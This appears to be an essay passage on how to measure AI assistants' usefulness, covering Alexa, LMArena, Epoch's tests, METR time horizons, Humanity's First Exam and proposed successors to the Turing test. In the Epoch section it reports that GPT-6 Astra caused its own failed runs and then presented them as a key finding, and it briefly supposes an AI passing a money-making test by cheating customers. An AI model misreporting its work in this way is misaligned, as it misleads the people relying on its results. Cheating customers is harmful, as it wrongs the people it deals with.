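By that standard the Alexa of 2020 did fairly well, because it usually managed the simple requests that people made most. But if its timers already rang on time, a far more capable assistant would score no higher on them. People also stop asking for things that have failed, so a log of their requests reflects their habits as much as the assistant's abilities. If the Slashdot reader who asked for a stopwatch and got a web search went back to setting timers, the log would show the assistant succeeding at nearly everything.

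In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt on large language models. Unlike the old software, a language model can interpret a request that nobody anticipated and choose among the actions available to it. It should understand a request for a stopwatch, though it still can't start one unless Amazon has given it a stopwatch function.

This was much of the generality Prasad had wanted, and it came largely from self-supervision, one of the attributes he had named. The models learned mostly from text that people had written, and they got much of their usefulness from learning to continue it as a human would. Prasad had treated imitating people as a distraction from building useful machines, but imitation and usefulness were less opposed than he thought. This doesn't make the Turing test a good goal, because the models' developers were not training them to fool an interrogator.

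Usage figures for Alexa+ would not establish how much better it is. Amazon included it with Prime subscriptions, so users have not necessarily chosen it over a rival, and only Amazon can see the usage logs.

### "None of these benchmarks are real"

Prasad returned to the subject five years later, as Amazon's head of artificial general intelligence. "None of these benchmarks are real," he told the journalist Heath (2025) in *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*, adding that he wanted "real-world utility". He said benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, could give a real comparison only if every company used the same training data and the tests were completely held out, meaning that developers kept the questions out of training so that a model couldn't score well by memorizing the answers.

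He had good grounds for the complaint about memorizing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Rewording the questions cut the models' accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. The models also showed signs of having memorized 72.5% of the questions, though a model might have answered many of those correctly without memorizing them. An average loss of 7 points leaves most of a high score intact, but it is larger than some of the leads that companies advertise.

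The demand for common training data is harder to defend. If two models learned from the same data, any difference in their scores would come from how their developers built them, which is what a scientist comparing methods wants to know. But a customer buys a finished model, and better data makes a better assistant, so a test of real-world utility should give a company credit for better data.

Heath called Prasad's stance convenient for Amazon. When they spoke, the previous version of Nova, the company's flagship model, ranked 79th on LMArena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request and picks the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site turns these votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. 79th was a poor position for a company of Amazon's size, even though fewer than 78 companies were ahead, because the site lists many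 versions from the same developers.

Prasad's criticism also fits LMArena poorly. Visitors make up their own requests, so there is no fixed list of questions for a model to memorize. Ordinary people judge the results, as they did in the Alexa Prize, and any developer's model can take part. It has some of the same weaknesses, since a voter may prefer a confident answer to a correct one and usually votes before acting on either. Prasad could fairly have said that LMArena measures preference rather than utility. Heath's better point was that Amazon could dismiss benchmarks only if it offered another account of progress.

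### Whose work counts as useful?

Without a shared test, each company can report satisfied customers, but nobody can compare the reports. Researchers have tried to build shared tests from real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

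That does not mean that the models saved 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget of text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Somebody who knew the subject had to catch the mistake, and the time spent checking reduces the time saved. In a later round, with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among six models, none met the employee standard either, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

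The 65% average leaves out the clearest success. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that job and removed it from the test. Removing it makes sense if the test is meant to show what remains to be done. But the average could stay at 65% for years while AI took over more and more of the office's work, so anyone using it to track progress would also have to count the tasks Epoch had removed.

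Epoch's tasks also come from one research group, and a broader test has to decide how much each kind of work matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize tests that choose fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Their argument is reasonable for someone deciding whether an expensive model is worth paying for. Such a test would include little of what Prasad's ambient devices do, because a cheap model can handle tasks like turning off the garage lights. Wanting to measure usefulness isn't enough to decide which of these tests is right, and a model could rank first on one and lower on another.

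### Twenty-seven hours of work

The evaluation group METR measures work by how long it takes people, rather than by its price. It times skilled professionals as they attempt tasks, mostly in software. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b ln t, where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are fitted to the results. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. At that point the left side is zero, so t = e^(a/b).

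Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an AI can run unattended, since AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. It also tracks progress much better than Alexa's command log, because METR can add longer tasks when models master the old ones. METR had to do so this year, having warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its earlier tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

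The rate of growth is more certain than the 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27 hours anywhere from about 12 to 62. The doublings also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

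How well this measures usefulness is more doubtful. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check, and METR calls them "cleaner" than most paid work. The November update added some tasks that need judgment. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

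Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, METR's warning about clean tasks would lead one to expect a gap in that direction.

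Household commands, by contrast, are very short tasks. Turning off a light takes a person a few seconds, and nobody would keep an assistant that managed it only half the time. METR also reports horizons at 80% success but not at 99%, because that would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR's method therefore can't easily measure the high reliability that household commands need.

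### Twenty commands a day

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed by Google researchers, tests this kind of reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept 432 of the questions private, which largely meets Prasad's demand for held-out tests. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and that a model passes a family only if it gets all four right across repeated attempts.

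The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only about 86% of families, partly because passing a family is harder than answering one question. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would answer four questions in a row correctly 89% of the time. If it tried each question twice, it would get all eight answers right 78% of the time. The models did better than 78%, so their errors must have been concentrated in particular families. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so a random sample of easy questions would probably give higher scores.

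If an assistant carries out each command correctly 98% of the time and a household gives it 20 commands a day, the chance of a day without a failure is 0.98^20, or about 67%. This assumes that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely.

| Chance that each command works | Days without a fault | Days with a fault in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 19 |
| 98% | 67% | 10 |
| 99% | 82% | 5 |
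| 99.9% | 98% | fewer than 1 |

An improvement from 98% to 99.9% would hardly show on most leaderboards, but the household would see a fault about every seven weeks instead of every three days.

In practice failures are not independent, and their distribution matters. Suppose a household has 50 commands, of which one always fails and the rest always work. If people used them all equally, the assistant would be right 98% of the time, but they would soon learn to avoid the bad one and have no more trouble. The old Alexa often failed this way. A language model can get a request right on one occasion and wrong on another, so people have to keep checking even when a request usually works. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

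Humanity's First Exam is only a rough guide to how often this would happen with a smart speaker. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and many speakers have no camera. But the exam doesn't include mishearing someone over a dishwasher or failing to connect to a light. Its average also gives every mistake equal weight, though unlocking the front door by mistake could do far more harm than playing the wrong song.

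### Making a million dollars

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind cofounder who was then running the chatbot company Inflection AI, proposed a much more ambitious measure, which was to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million. Fortune (2023) reported that he agreed with Prasad that the Turing test was out of date. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman imagined such a system selling, manufacturing, hiring and planning with only a small team of human managers. He argued that an AI that could do all this would be a productive worker in its own right rather than just a tool.

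Unlike Prasad's household requests, this would test whether an AI can choose its own intermediate goals, recover from setbacks over months, and deal with suppliers and customers who have their own interests. Anyone could also check the result on a bank statement.

A single success would prove little, however, because a program could pass by luck. A gambler who stakes the whole $100,000 on a tenfold win at fair odds will succeed one time in ten, so about 100 of 1,000 programs that did only this would pass. Researchers would need many runs, at $100,000 each, to tell skill from luck. Hackaday objected that most people would fail the test, and suggested that a simple spreadsheet script trading on mutual fund performance might do as well as an AI. An AI could also pass by cheating its customers, although Prasad had objected to the Turing test partly because it rewards deception.

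"The next Turing tests", a proposal published in *Science* in August 2026, treats the harm an AI does to other people as central. José Hernández-Orallo and six coauthors argue that comparing AI with humans still distorts ideas of progress, even though researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a benchmark years ago. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, they would judge AI from three standpoints. Diversity is about whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role. Partnership is about whether working with it makes people more capable over time, and systemicity is about whether using it is good for society as a whole.

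Prasad shared some of these aims, since he wanted AI to augment human intelligence and improve life equitably. But neither aim affected the star ratings in the Alexa Prize, and user satisfaction is poor evidence of either. A child who asks a speaker to spell every difficult word gets a useful answer each time but may never learn to spell, which would count against the speaker when judging partnership. Judging systemicity would also mean considering people who never chose to use the assistant, such as those who receive email that it wrote in its owner's name.

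These standpoints cover more of what people mean by useful than any rating or bank balance, but they are much harder to turn into a measurement. To find out how a smart speaker affects children's spelling, researchers would have to compare children with and without one for a year or more, and Amazon might replace the model it uses before the study ended.
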